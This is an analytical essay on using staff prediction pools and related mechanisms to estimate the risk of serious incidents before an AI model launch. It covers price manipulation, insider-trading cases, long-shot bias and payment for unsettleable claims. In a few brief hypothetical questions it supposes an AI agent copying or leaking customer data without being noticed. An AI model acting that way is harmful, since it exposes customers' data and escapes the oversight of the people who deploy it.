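Suppose again that Leah is the last to enter the pool of twenty. If she puts nothing on a serious incident, she gives up about $9 in expected winnings compared with her best allocation, and the price ends at 1.9% instead of 2.8%. If she owns $200,000 in company shares and expects a delayed launch to cut their value by 2%, a delay would cost her $4,000. Hiding her worry then pays off if it lowers the chance of a delay by even a quarter of a percentage point.

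Someone who wants to stop the launch can do the reverse. Suppose the developer has promised to delay it if the price of a serious incident reaches 5%. If the last entrant believes the probability is 2%, and colleagues have put 2% of their tokens on a serious incident, the entrant can raise the price to 5% by placing 62 tokens on it, at an expected cost of about $36.

Owning shares can also lead an honest person to put more tokens on an incident. Suppose a serious incident would halve Tom's total wealth. With logarithmic utility, a dollar would then be worth twice as much to him, so claims on a serious incident work as insurance. If he believes the chance of one is 2%, he will buy small amounts of these claims as if it were 3.9%. An organiser who knows Tom owns shares therefore can't tell which way to correct his allocation without knowing whether he is thinking about the launch or his savings.

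Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no finite budget for rewards can guarantee honest reports from experts who have their own interests in the decision. Their example is a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of a hurricane before it decides how much to spend on flood barriers. One scientist owns property that the barriers would devalue, and another has ties to a construction company. If spending rises in proportion to the average forecast, then for some sets of beliefs, manipulation changes it by at least

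(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for rewards, ℓ is how steeply spending rises with the average forecast, and n is the number of experts. Doubling the budget or the number of experts halves the minimum distortion, and halving the steepness cuts it to a quarter. Wüthrich and colleagues also design payments that come close to this minimum by concentrating the rewards where the decision is most sensitive to the forecasts.

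The steepness is probably the easiest of these for a developer to change. A rule that delays the launch at 5% and does nothing at 4.9% gives people a strong reason to push the price over the threshold or hold it below when it is close. Adding precautions gradually would be better, for example by reducing the number of customers who get the new model at first for each percentage point above 2%. Bribes are easier to deal with than personal interests. If the budget for rewards is large enough compared with what a briber could gain from the decision, bribing the experts costs more than it is worth.

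Other traders may not undo a manipulation. Wüthrich and colleagues cite an empirical study by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), which found that manipulated prices in prediction markets could persist for 60 days, especially when there were few participants and little trading. A safety team's market would have both, and 60 days is a third of the six months in the invented exercise. In a pool that closes at noon on Friday, colleagues have only until then to respond.

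The organiser can ask participants to declare shares and launch bonuses, and can calculate the price with and without the people who have the most to gain. Whoever decides on the launch should not hold tokens. The developer could also decide on the launch first and use the forecast only to decide how closely to monitor the model afterward. Participants would then have less influence to gain by manipulating the forecast, but it would come too late to inform the launch, which is the most important decision.

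### Why confidential knowledge needs an internal exercise

Ines could earn much more by betting on a public prediction market, if one covered incidents at her company, but she might lose her job. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reposted a February 2026 report from WIRED, OpenAI dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company did not disclose the employee's name or trades. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently changed its policy to ban such bets explicitly. Few of the more than 100 companies that Semafor contacted had a similar rule.

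Prosecutors have since charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (May 2026) that he used confidential search data to make about $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket. He contests the charges, and his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss them, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that the bets were gambling rather than financial contracts, that US law doesn't reach a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

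The same district court ruled on 26 October that a similar case could go ahead against a soldier accused of betting on a secret US military operation (Legal 500, *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed*, 2026). The court held that the law on commodities trading covers people who trade on misappropriated information, but left open until trial whether the bets count as "swaps", the kind of financial contract that the law regulates. The ruling weakens part of Spagnuolo's defence without settling it, and doesn't address his argument about foreign betting.

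Bets by insiders like Ines can make prices in public markets more informative, and Gizmodo notes that Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have courted insiders for that reason. But the Associated Press (2026) reports that Polymarket has rewritten its rules to ban trading by anyone who might have confidential information or could influence the outcome. Ines fits both descriptions. Even if her bet were legal, a sudden rise in the price could alert attackers to a weakness before her company had fixed it.

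In an internal exercise, the employer can give written permission to use confidential information and keep the prices inside the company. The permission should specify which information it covers, since Ines may have seen customer data that her employer has no right to let her use. It should also forbid participants from using the prices to bet or trade shares elsewhere. Letting the whole company see the prices wouldn't make them public. Google told CBS News that every employee had access to the tool Spagnuolo used, but that betting on what it showed was still a serious breach of policy (*Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, 2026).

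## Turning prices into probabilities of rare incidents

In the invented pool, 40 of the 2,000 tickets are on a serious incident, so its price is 2%. The organiser could mislead managers by telling them that the safety team sees a 2% chance, because a price can be several times the group's average belief. The gap can be especially large, relative to the price, when an outcome is unlikely.

### Why the price can differ from the average belief

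Suppose a developer asks 100 staff whether there will be a serious incident. Each has 100 tokens to spend on "yes" or "no" claims, and each claim pays 1 token if it turns out right. Everyone wants the highest expected winnings and ignores their own effect on the price. Anyone who thinks the chance of an incident is higher than the price of a "yes" claim spends everything on "yes", and everyone else spends everything on "no".

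Let π be the price of "yes" and s the share of people whose belief exceeds it. Each "yes" claim needs a matching "no" claim to form a complete set, so the two sides must buy equal numbers:

s/π = (1 − s)/(1 − π)

This holds only if s = π, so the price equals the share of people who believe the probability is higher than the price. Manski (2005) derived this result for prediction markets in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* and noted that it also applies to a two-outcome pool that pays out all the money.

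If 90 of the 100 staff put the probability at 1% and the other 10 put it at 30%, the price is 10%. At that price, the 10 buy 10,000 "yes" claims with their 1,000 tokens, and the 90 buy 10,000 "no" claims with their 9,000. The average belief is only 3.9%. If the 10 believed 90% instead of 30%, the average would rise to 9.9%, but the price would stay at 10%.

The same price is compatible with many other sets of beliefs. The average is lowest if 90 people think an incident is impossible and 10 put it just above 10%, which gives about 1%. It is highest if 90 people put it just below 10% and 10 are certain it will happen, which gives about 19%. In general, the average must lie between π² and 2π − π²:

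| Price | Lowest possible average belief | Highest possible average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 3.96% |

Manski calls prices near zero very informative because the interval of possible average beliefs is narrow in percentage points. For a safety decision, the ratio of the highest possible average to the lowest often matters more. That ratio is 3 at a price of 50% and 99 at a price of 2%.

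Letting people see the price doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the ten worried staff lower their estimate from 30% to 20% after seeing it, and the other ninety raise theirs from 1% to 5%. The average belief rises to 6.5%, but each person's estimate is still on the same side of the 10% price as before, so nobody changes their bet and the price doesn't move.

### The case for reading prices as averages

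Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had described a worst case. If traders have logarithmic utility, someone with wealth y who believes the probability is q will buy

y(q − π)/(π(1 − π))

claims, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales have to cancel out, which happens only when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With equal wealth, the price in the example would be 3.9%. The ten worried staff would each spend only 27 of their 100 tokens on "yes", and the others would each spend 74 on "no".

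For other common attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price usually stayed close to the average belief. When beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of that average. A gap that small hardly matters for an election. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a claim on George W. Bush's victory cost 55 cents, and they used their models to estimate that the average belief was between 54% and 59%. But for an incident priced at 2%, an error of one point is half the price.

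Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared market prices with about 1.4 million probabilities that players had entered in an online American football contest. Prices were generally close to the players' average. Unlikely wins were priced slightly below it, whereas Manski's model predicts prices above the average when a few people are much more worried than the rest. However, the contestants weren't necessarily the people trading, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz had removed about 40% of them for answering 0% or 100% too often. The data are good evidence against applying Manski's model to football, but we can learn little from them about events with a 1% chance.

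A staff exercise with fixed budgets resembles Manski's model more than a public market does. As in Leah's case, even someone with logarithmic utility will bet the whole budget on one outcome if they have a few thousand dollars in savings. Equal budgets therefore stop people from showing how strongly they disagree with the price.

Manski assumed a large population, but a small group can produce the same result. If 18 of 20 participants believe 1% and two believe 30%, the pool can again settle at 10%, and nobody can gain by moving a token, even after allowing for their own effect on the price. Real staff may still spread their tokens out of caution or habit, so it is reasonable to start by reading the price as the average belief and to use Manski's limits to show how wrong that reading could be. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves advise caution when prices are close to 0% or 100%, when beliefs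 vary widely or when something constrains trading, all of which could apply here.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects to Manski on different grounds. It says that supporters of prediction markets claim that prices predict events well, and have never claimed that prices match the average belief. This is a fair defence of election markets, because anyone can check their past prices against election results. A developer with no past serious incidents to check its prices against can't use this defence, so it needs some idea of how experts' beliefs produced those prices.

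### Pools with three outcomes

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proposed in 1959 that a betting pool could combine several people's probabilities into one set. Brown and Lin (2012), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, summarise the model. Person i has a budget bᵢ, gives outcome j a probability pᵢⱼ and bets only on the outcomes with the highest ratio of probability to price, pᵢⱼ/πⱼ. Eisenberg and Gale proved that exactly one set of prices is consistent with everyone betting this way.

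Finding those prices is a matter of maximising a formula. Patz and Picur (1975), in *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, give it as

Σᵢ bᵢ log(Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ)

where ξᵢⱼ is the share of the bets on outcome j that belongs to person i, so the shares for each outcome add up to 1. They solve a case with three people who have equal budgets and give three horses these probabilities:

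| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second person | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Third person | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 61.7% | 27.5% | 10.8% |
| Price in the pool | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The first person bets everything on horse 2, the second bets everything on horse 1, and the third splits the money equally between horses 1 and 3. The favourite's price is then below its average probability, and the other two horses' prices are above theirs.

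The same thing can happen with incidents. Suppose 17 of the 20 safety staff assign 92% to no incident, 7% to a minor one and 1% to a serious one, while the other three assign 70%, 15% and 15%. The 17 put all their tokens on "no incident", and the three split theirs equally between the other two outcomes. The price of a serious incident is then 7.5%, although the average belief is 3.1%. The price would still be 7.5% if the 17 assigned 0% to a serious incident and 93% to no incident. Eisenberg and Gale recognised this problem, and Freeman and Pennock note that the pool's odds sometimes don't reflect some people's beliefs.

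Brown and Lin show that prices also approach these values when people bet one after another, each looking only at the current odds. For two horses, they prove that if beliefs follow a beta distribution, a common bell-shaped or skewed pattern, the less likely horse's price is higher than the average belief about its chance of winning. Suppose staff beliefs about the probability of a serious incident follow a beta distribution with an average of 2%, where 63% of staff give a probability below 2% and 8% give one above 5%. In a large group, the price would be 5.7%. Long-shot bias can therefore appear even if people are right on average and nobody misjudges small probabilities or enjoys gambling.

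### Probabilities smaller than one token

If all 20 participants believe that the chance of a serious incident is 0.2%, they can't express it with 100 tokens each, because one token stands for 1%. If each of them places one token on the incident to be safe, the pooled estimate is 1%, five times what anyone believes. If nobody places one, the estimate is 0%. It is 0.2% only if exactly four people place one token each. A market maker can sell fractions of a claim, but lowering an already low price takes a lot of tokens.

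The easiest remedy is to give each expert more tokens. With 10,000 each, the smallest step is 0.01%, and the prize can stay the same. But experts who used to place one token in 100 may now place 100 in 10,000 without thinking about whether they mean 1% or 0.2%. Showing the odds next to the number of tokens, such as "20 tokens = 1 in 500", might help, though not for an expert who has no idea whether the chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

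A severity ladder divides a rare event into more likely steps. The developer could ask for the chance of any incident, then the chance that it is serious if one happens, then the chance that it kills someone if it is serious. If the answers are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of a fatal incident is 0.1%. In a direct pool, that would be 2 tokens out of 2,000. The later claims have to be conditional, so the developer returns the tokens if the earlier step doesn't happen. Since participants would get their tokens back most of the time, they would have less reason to think hard about the later steps. Errors also multiply, so if each answer is 1.5 times too high, the final figure is about 3.4 times too high.

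There is some evidence that multiplying separate prices works better than pricing a combination directly. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied bets on the US exchange Kalshi that pay only if several sports results all come true. These bets cost more than the product of the separate prices, even when those prices matched how often the results occurred, and the excess grew with the number of results. But the results came from different games, so it was reasonable to treat them as independent. For steps in the same incident, only conditional answers can be multiplied safely.

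Comparison lotteries don't rely on small numbers of tokens. The organiser could offer Ines a choice between $1,000 if a serious incident occurs and $1,000 if a computer draws one of 5 winning numbers out of 1,000. If she prefers the first, she presumably thinks the chance of an incident is above 0.5%. The organiser then changes the number of winning numbers until she has no preference. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter because the prize is the same either way, but any stake she has in the launch still matters.

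*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to use lotteries to elicit probabilities from medical experts on oesophageal cancer. The experts found many of the lotteries hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical. The procedure was also far too slow for the several thousand probabilities the project needed. A developer with three questions could spare the time, but its staff may find a serious AI incident just as hard to picture. Small mistakes also cost little money, since choosing a 0.1% chance of $1,000 over a 0.3% chance loses $2 on average.

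Another option is to ask about many systems at once. If each of 50 customers' installations has a 0.2% chance of a serious incident, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 9.5%, which participants can express easily. But if all 50 use the same model, one flaw could affect them all, and the chance of at least one incident might be close to 0.2%. A price of 9.5% could therefore mean a risk to each installation of anywhere from 0.2% to 9.5%. A claim that pays for every installation affected avoids this ambiguity, since the expected number affected is 0.1 whether or not the risks are linked. Asking about a longer period also raises the probability. A constant 0.2% risk every six months becomes 2% over five years, but the developer will have replaced the model several times by then.

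For the hypothetical developer, the best combination is more tokens and a severity ladder, because experts would still be asked about its own system over the next six months. Lotteries would be a useful check on the one or two numbers that matter most to the launch decision.

### Correcting prices with past results

If the organiser knew how often past events at each price had occurred, it could correct new prices. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, did this for Kalshi and Polymarket using 353 million trades. The method fits the formula

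logit(P) = a + b × logit(π)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and P is the corrected probability. The intercept a captures a general tendency for prices to be too high or too low. If a is zero and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, which produces long-shot bias. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. It also varied by subject. More than a month ahead, it was 1.74 for sports, 1.73 for politics, 1.37 for weather and 0.96 for entertainment. With a set to zero, these values would turn a price of 2% into very different probabilities:

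| Value of b | Corrected probability for a price of 2% |
|---|---|
| 0.96 (entertainment) | 2.3% |
| 1.32 (overall average) | 0.58% |
| 1.74 (sports) | 0.11% |

Nobody knows which of these subjects an AI incident most resembles. Le also left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so applying the formula to 2% extrapolates beyond the data. Even within the data, Le estimates that about half the variation in b is noise. The wide range in the table is a useful warning, but reporting the middle row's 0.58% would be false precision.

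A market's accuracy can also change over time. Moshrefi found that sports prices on Kalshi matched results in the middle of a contract's life but matched them less closely as the contract neared its end. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns more generally that good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy for very unlikely outcomes.

A developer could collect its own data by asking the same staff about more common events, such as short outages, under the same rules. That would show whether they tend to overprice events they put at 10% or 20%, but the developer would still have to guess whether the same correction holds at 1%.

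### Correcting for the people behind the price

An organiser who can see individual allocations doesn't have to rely on the price. Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001), in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, tested a two-stage method in five experiments with 8 to 13 Stanford students each. In every round, one of ten outcomes was true, and students privately drew balls from an urn that contained three balls for that outcome and one for each of the other nine.

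In the first stage, students traded claims, which let the researchers estimate their attitudes to risk. In the second, they received new draws and divided 100 tickets among the ten outcomes, with at least one ticket on each. Their pay rose with the logarithm of the number of tickets on the true outcome. For example, 10 tickets earned 516 francs and 50 earned 854. This amounts to a logarithmic scoring rule, so the method scores people directly. Because of the one-ticket minimum, nobody could report a probability below 1%.

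To combine the allocations, Chen and colleagues multiplied them instead of averaging them. If person i put a share pₛᵢ of their tickets on outcome s, its combined probability was proportional to

p₁ₛ^β₁ × p₂ₛ^β₂ × … × pₙₛ^βₙ

with the person's number written first. Someone cautious spreads tickets too evenly, so an exponent β above 1 sharpens their forecast. An exponent below 1 flattens the forecast of someone who likes to gamble. Chen and colleagues calculated each person's exponent from the value of their holdings in the first-stage market, divided by a measure of how risky those holdings were. They then adjusted all the exponents according to whether the market's prices added up to more or less than the winning payoff.

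They compared each forecast with the one that somebody who had seen every draw would have made. In this table, 0 is a perfect match and lower numbers are better:

| Method | First experiment | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all ten outcomes | 1.98 | 1.62 |
| Market prices | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Best individual | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| Multiplied forecasts, no risk correction | 1.11 | 0.36 |
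| Multiplied forecasts with risk correction | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Both ways of multiplying did much better than the market in the last four experiments. The correction for risk attitudes helped a lot in the first experiment, which had only seven forecasting rounds, but made no difference on average in the others. A developer should therefore hesitate to run an extra market just to estimate its staff's attitudes to risk.

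Multiplying worked for the students because their draws were independent and all ten outcomes were equally likely at the start. But safety staff have most of their information in common. Suppose 19 of them know only the public baseline of 2%, and Ines, who has seen her logs, puts the chance of a serious incident at 10%. Multiplying all twenty forecasts counts the public evidence twenty times and gives a chance of about 1 in 10³³.

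Chen, Fine and Huberman later added a coordination game to their method to identify what everyone already knew and correct for it. The idea is to count the public baseline once and multiply its odds by a factor for each person's private evidence. The baseline odds are 1 to 49 and Ines's are 1 to 9, so her factor is 49/9, or about 5.4. The other 19 have no private evidence, so each has a factor of 1. The combined odds are therefore 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%, which is what Ines believes.

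Suppose Tom has also seen something worrying and believes the probability is 4%. If his evidence is independent of Ines's, the combined probability is 18.5%, higher than either of them believes. If he has only heard about her logs, it is still 10%. A simple average of the twenty beliefs would give 2.5%. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the same problem with medical tests. If one test tends to give a false alarm whenever another does, treating their positive results as independent exaggerates the chance of disease. Someone has to ask Ines and Tom whether they read the same logs, because no formula can determine that.

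### Reporting the 2% as a range

The invented pool's price of 2% has several possible readings:

| Assumption | Implied probability of a confirmed serious incident |
|---|---|
| Everyone allocates tokens in proportion to their beliefs | Average belief of 2% |
| Everyone maximises expected winnings in a large pool | Average belief between 0.04% and 5.6% |
| Long-shot bias resembles that on Kalshi | Between 0.1% and 2.3% |

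The upper limit of 5.6% is higher than Manski's 3.96% because this pool has three outcomes. People who bet on a minor incident may also think a serious one is underpriced, even though they don't bet on it.

These figures cover only incidents that the panel confirms. If 60% of incidents are detected, the chance that one occurs is 1.7 times as high. The developer could therefore report a price of 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.1% to 6% for a confirmed serious incident and about 0.2% to 10% for any serious incident, detected or not. These ranges are judgments about how to read the price, not confidence intervals, and nobody can say how often such a range would contain the true probability.

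The organiser should also report how concentrated the tickets are. Forty tickets could mean that all twenty people placed two each, perhaps out of habit, or that two people placed twenty each and the rest placed none. In the second case, those two may have evidence like Ines's and Tom's, and their combined evidence could justify a probability well above the top of the range. Asking everyone to submit relevant evidence anonymously would be safer than approaching the two directly.

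Suppose the developer has promised to delay the launch if the chance of a confirmed serious incident reaches 5%. The price of 2% is below that threshold, but the range includes 5%, so the developer would need more evidence before relying on the pool to approve the launch.

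## Paying for claims that cannot be settled in time

In the invented exercise, a panel rules nine months after participants place their tokens, but some of the questions that matter most to an AI developer won't have an answer by then. An agent may already have copied customer data without leaving an obvious trace, and most participants will have left their jobs before a claim about a mass-casualty accident by 2045 is settled. To pay people for these forecasts, the organiser has to compare them with something other than the outcome, and most proposals use the other participants' answers. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such methods and doesn't yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak.

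### Guess of guesses

The simplest substitute pays people for coming close to what everyone else says. Court and colleagues (2018), as described by Lehmann, tried this with Australian box-office takings. In their "guess of guesses", participants estimated takings and earned more the closer they came to the median estimate. They did better than random guessing, but the same people were much more accurate on a separate set of questions, in a pool that paid out on actual takings. Those questions may have been easier, and it is unclear how well participants understood the median rule. These results suggest that a guess of guesses might replace a pool that nobody can settle, but they give little reason to add one when the pool can be settled.

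The median can work for films because many people have a rough impression and their errors partly cancel out. Ines, however, has logs that her 19 colleagues haven't seen. She gives a serious incident a 10% chance but expects the median to be 2%, so she earns most by writing 2%. Even if she wrote 10%, the median of the twenty answers would not change. In Lehmann's example, a player recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph but types "lynx" because the other player probably won't know the species. Paying for a direct match can at best reveal what everybody already knows, which for an incident claim is the public baseline.

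Reporting honestly is therefore an equilibrium only if all participants expect the median to match their own belief. They can also agree to report the same convenient number, which is always an equilibrium and pays everyone the maximum.

Asking people to predict the forecasts of a better-informed group may work better than asking them to predict their peers' forecasts. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021), also described by Lehmann, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts each. Some earned a flat fee, others earned more for matching the outcome, and the rest earned more for matching the forecasts of a separate team with a strong record. Those paid for matching the team were clearly more accurate than those on a flat fee, and not significantly worse than those paid on outcomes. But they probably assumed that the skilled team would be close to the truth. Ines knows that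 no outside team has read her logs, so she would still write 2% unless someone showed the team her logs first.

An organiser can pay forecasters quickly by comparing their answers with those of their peers. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes forecasters who judged whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. For each batch of ten findings, the organisers estimated each person's accuracy from the other forecasters' answers and paid the top four $80, $40, $20 and $20, without waiting for the new studies.

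### Bayesian markets

Aurélien Baillon's Bayesian market (2017) uses a yes-or-no question and relies on people's own opinions affecting their estimates of everyone else's. Suppose the developer asks its staff, "Has one of our agents leaked customer data without our noticing?" Anyone who answers "yes" buys an asset from the organiser, and anyone who answers "no" sells one. The asset's payout in tokens is the share of that person's colleagues who answer "yes", so it pays 0.4 tokens if 40% do.

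Suppose all staff start with the same beliefs (the numbers are invented). They put the chance of a leak at 25%. If there was a leak, 60% of staff will have noticed something that makes them think so. If there wasn't, false alarms will make 20% think there was. Before considering their own experience, staff therefore expect 25% × 60% + 75% × 20% = 30% of their colleagues to think there was a leak.

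Ines has noticed something, which raises her probability of a leak from 25% to 50%, because there is a leak in half of the cases where someone notices something. She now expects 50% × 60% + 50% × 20% = 40% of her colleagues to think "yes". Tom has noticed nothing, so his probability of a leak falls to 14% and he expects 26% to think "yes". If the organiser sets the price at 0.35 tokens, Ines expects to gain 0.05 tokens by buying and Tom expects to gain 0.09 by selling. Both do best by answering honestly, even though neither will find out whether there was a leak.

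This works only if people share the same starting beliefs, have one piece of evidence each and expect others to be honest. The organiser also has to guess a price between 26% and 40%. If Ines expects more than one in eight of her worried colleagues to say "no" out of caution, her estimate of the "yes" share falls below 35% and she earns more by saying "no" herself, even if she feels no pressure to be cautious.

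A unanimous "no" is also an equilibrium. The asset is then worth nothing, and everyone who sold it keeps 0.35 tokens, several times what they would expect to earn by answering honestly. It would remain an equilibrium even if the organiser cancelled all trades when the answers were unanimous, so that nobody profited from agreeing, because anyone who alone answered "yes" would pay 0.35 tokens for a worthless asset.

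People do find such equilibria. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which online workers received private signals and were paid according to how their reports compared with one another's. They quickly coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, while a group on fixed pay reported more truthfully. Coordination was easy because the game had many rounds and showed the possible earnings on screen. A safety team would have fewer rounds but an obvious answer to coordinate on.

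Peer betting, a close relative of the Bayesian market, has had better results. In a 2025 study by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, it led 10% more people to admit that they had broken safety guidance on infectious disease, which suggests that it can overcome some embarrassment. But in a separate study, a Bayesian market made answers no more truthful than simply asking. The Bayesian truth serum, which also asks participants to predict how others will answer, looks even less suitable for a team of twenty. According to *Eliciting health beliefs*, it needs a large, well-mixed group and takes more effort from each person.

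Another limitation is that a Bayesian market gives yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities. The organiser could ask whether the chance of an incident is above 1%, above 2% and so on, but Lehmann thinks a long series of such questions would be impractical and tiring.

### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market pays according to its own final price. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have people state a probability one after another, with each person seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, a random draw decides whether the market ends. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for moving the forecast towards the final one. If someone changes the forecast from q′ to q and the final forecast is r, their score is

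r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

Suppose Ines raises the forecast from 2% to 10%, and each point of score is worth 100 tokens. She gains 8.4 tokens if the final forecast is 10%, and loses 5.1 if later participants bring it back to 2%.

Honesty is an equilibrium if participants are rational and risk-neutral, share the same starting beliefs, and hold evidence that is independent given the true outcome. This means that someone who already knew the outcome would learn nothing about one person's evidence from seeing another's. Enough people must also forecast after each person who receives a score, because otherwise that person could gain by misleading the final forecaster.

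Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later forecasts are enough to keep forecasters honest. If 70% of staff would see a warning sign before an incident and 30% would see one when no incident was coming, the formula gives 6. If the figures are 10% and 2%, which is closer to Ines's situation, it gives 614. Fewer may be enough, since the formula is a cautious bound, but with the second pair of figures it guarantees nothing for a team of twenty. The independence assumption also fails if Ines and Tom have read the same logs.

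Everyone repeating the starting forecast of 2% is also an equilibrium. Nobody earns anything this way, because nobody improves on anyone else's forecast, and Srinivasan and colleagues consider it less plausible than honesty. Staff at a developer may still accept earning nothing to avoid an awkward conversation, especially as Ines would lose 5.1 tokens by being the only one to depart from 2%. Srinivasan and colleagues also mention that an organiser could put trusted people last. For a developer, these could be outside reviewers who have read the logs, which would protect better against an opinion shared within the company than a random ending would. They presented no experiment and called testing the most important next step.

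*From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) proposes a market more like a token exercise. Participants trade claims for play money, and a random draw decides whether the claims pay, with a probability equal to the final price. If a claim on a serious incident closes at 10%, it has a 10% chance of paying, whether or not an incident ever happens. The organiser invites participants to trade as if the real outcome decided the payoff.

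Suppose Ines buys 100 claims at 2%, for 2 tokens, and then posts her logs. If her colleagues find them convincing and the price rises to 10%, her claims are worth 10 tokens on average. This gives her a reason to publish her evidence, whereas in a pool she would lose tokens by alerting others before the close. Her evidence may be more useful to the developer than the price.

The follow-up, *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026), describes a version with equal starting budgets and a public chat, and proves when it works. It also shows why people need to exchange evidence as well as probabilities. Suppose a hypothesis and two alternatives are equally likely. One expert has ruled out the first alternative and another has ruled out the second, so each gives the hypothesis a 50% chance. If they shared their evidence, they could prove the hypothesis. But if they see only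 each other's 50% and assume that they have the same evidence, they both stay at 50%. Real markets can also fail to combine participants' private information, as three of six did in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer, 2009).

In the basic model, honesty is an equilibrium if every participant expects the others to follow the invitation and to expect the same of everyone else. Evidence must also be verifiable, nobody can be swayed by claims without proof, and there must be enough uninformed traders to keep the price in line with the public evidence. These conditions might hold for Ines's logs, but they would not hold for an engineer's hunch.

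Traders' expectations can sustain any other price too. If everyone expects the market to close at 2%, a claim is worth 2% and nobody gains by moving the price, whatever the logs show. Osipov and Osipov expect trades without supporting evidence to have little effect, and point out that anyone can later compare the final price with the chat. This helps because a price of 2% would look suspicious beside logs that justify 10%. But the logs appear in the chat only if Ines posts them, and she may be reluctant to because her head of department can read the chat.

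### Random audits

An organiser can settle only a small random sample of claims instead of paying for agreement. Lehmann notes that under a proper scoring rule, experts still do best by answering honestly, even if the organiser will probably never check the answer. Multiplying every possible payoff by the same probability doesn't change which answer has the highest expected payoff.

Suppose the developer wants to know which of 50 customers' installations have had an undetected leak, and a thorough investigation of one costs $20,000. Investigating all 50 would cost $1 million. The organiser could instead run a small pool on each installation, wait until staff have placed all their tokens, then pick five installations at random and investigate them for $100,000. A $2,000 prize fund would pay $400 in each of those five pools instead of $40 in each of the 50, so the expected prize per pool would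 still be $40. The choice has to be random, because if managers chose the five, staff would also be forecasting which ones managers would want to investigate.

A trial on the forecasting platform Foretold gives some idea of how this works. Forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for spot-checking books, would conclude about ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. She then spent six hours investigating eight of the claims, picked at random. On a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, the combined forecast of 19 people with an interest in forecasting scored about −0.5. Her initial guesses and a group of online workers both scored about −4.

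The forecasts cost about 20% more than having Van Nostrand do the work, and a dollar spent on the 19 forecasters bought about 72% as much information as a dollar spent on her. The savings should come from checking a much smaller share of the claims, but the trial didn't test that, because eight out of ten were checked. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources, but not their probabilities, before she reached her conclusions, which may have made her easier to predict. In two smaller trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted her conclusions poorly.

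Audits are less vulnerable to conformity than the other substitutes. If Ines bets on a leak and everyone else bets on "no leak", she still wins if the investigators find one. However, participants are forecasting what the investigators will conclude, so the investigators have to be as independent as a settlement panel. Investigations also cannot yet settle claims about 2045.

### Choosing a substitute

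| Method | Honesty is an equilibrium if | Is a convenient answer also an equilibrium? | Use for incident claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of guesses | Everyone expects the median to match their own belief | Yes, and it pays the maximum | Finding out what staff regard as the accepted answer |
| Bayesian market | People share starting beliefs and expect honest answers | Yes | Anonymous yes-or-no questions in a large group |
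| Sequential forecasts (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Many people with independent evidence forecast later | Yes, but it pays nothing | Distant risks, with informed outsiders forecasting last |
| Play-money market with chat (Osipov and Osipov) | Everyone expects others to follow the invitation and share verifiable evidence | Yes, at any price | Collecting evidence that people are free to share |
| Random audit | Audits are random and investigators impartial | No, if investigators can find the truth | Past or present incidents that are costly to verify |

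The developer should use random audits for a leak that may already have happened. For a disaster decades away, it would do better to write claims about milder events that a panel can settle within a year or two. If it wants a probability for the disaster itself, it can ask outside reviewers to forecast after the staff have done so, but it should treat the result as a summary of the discussion.

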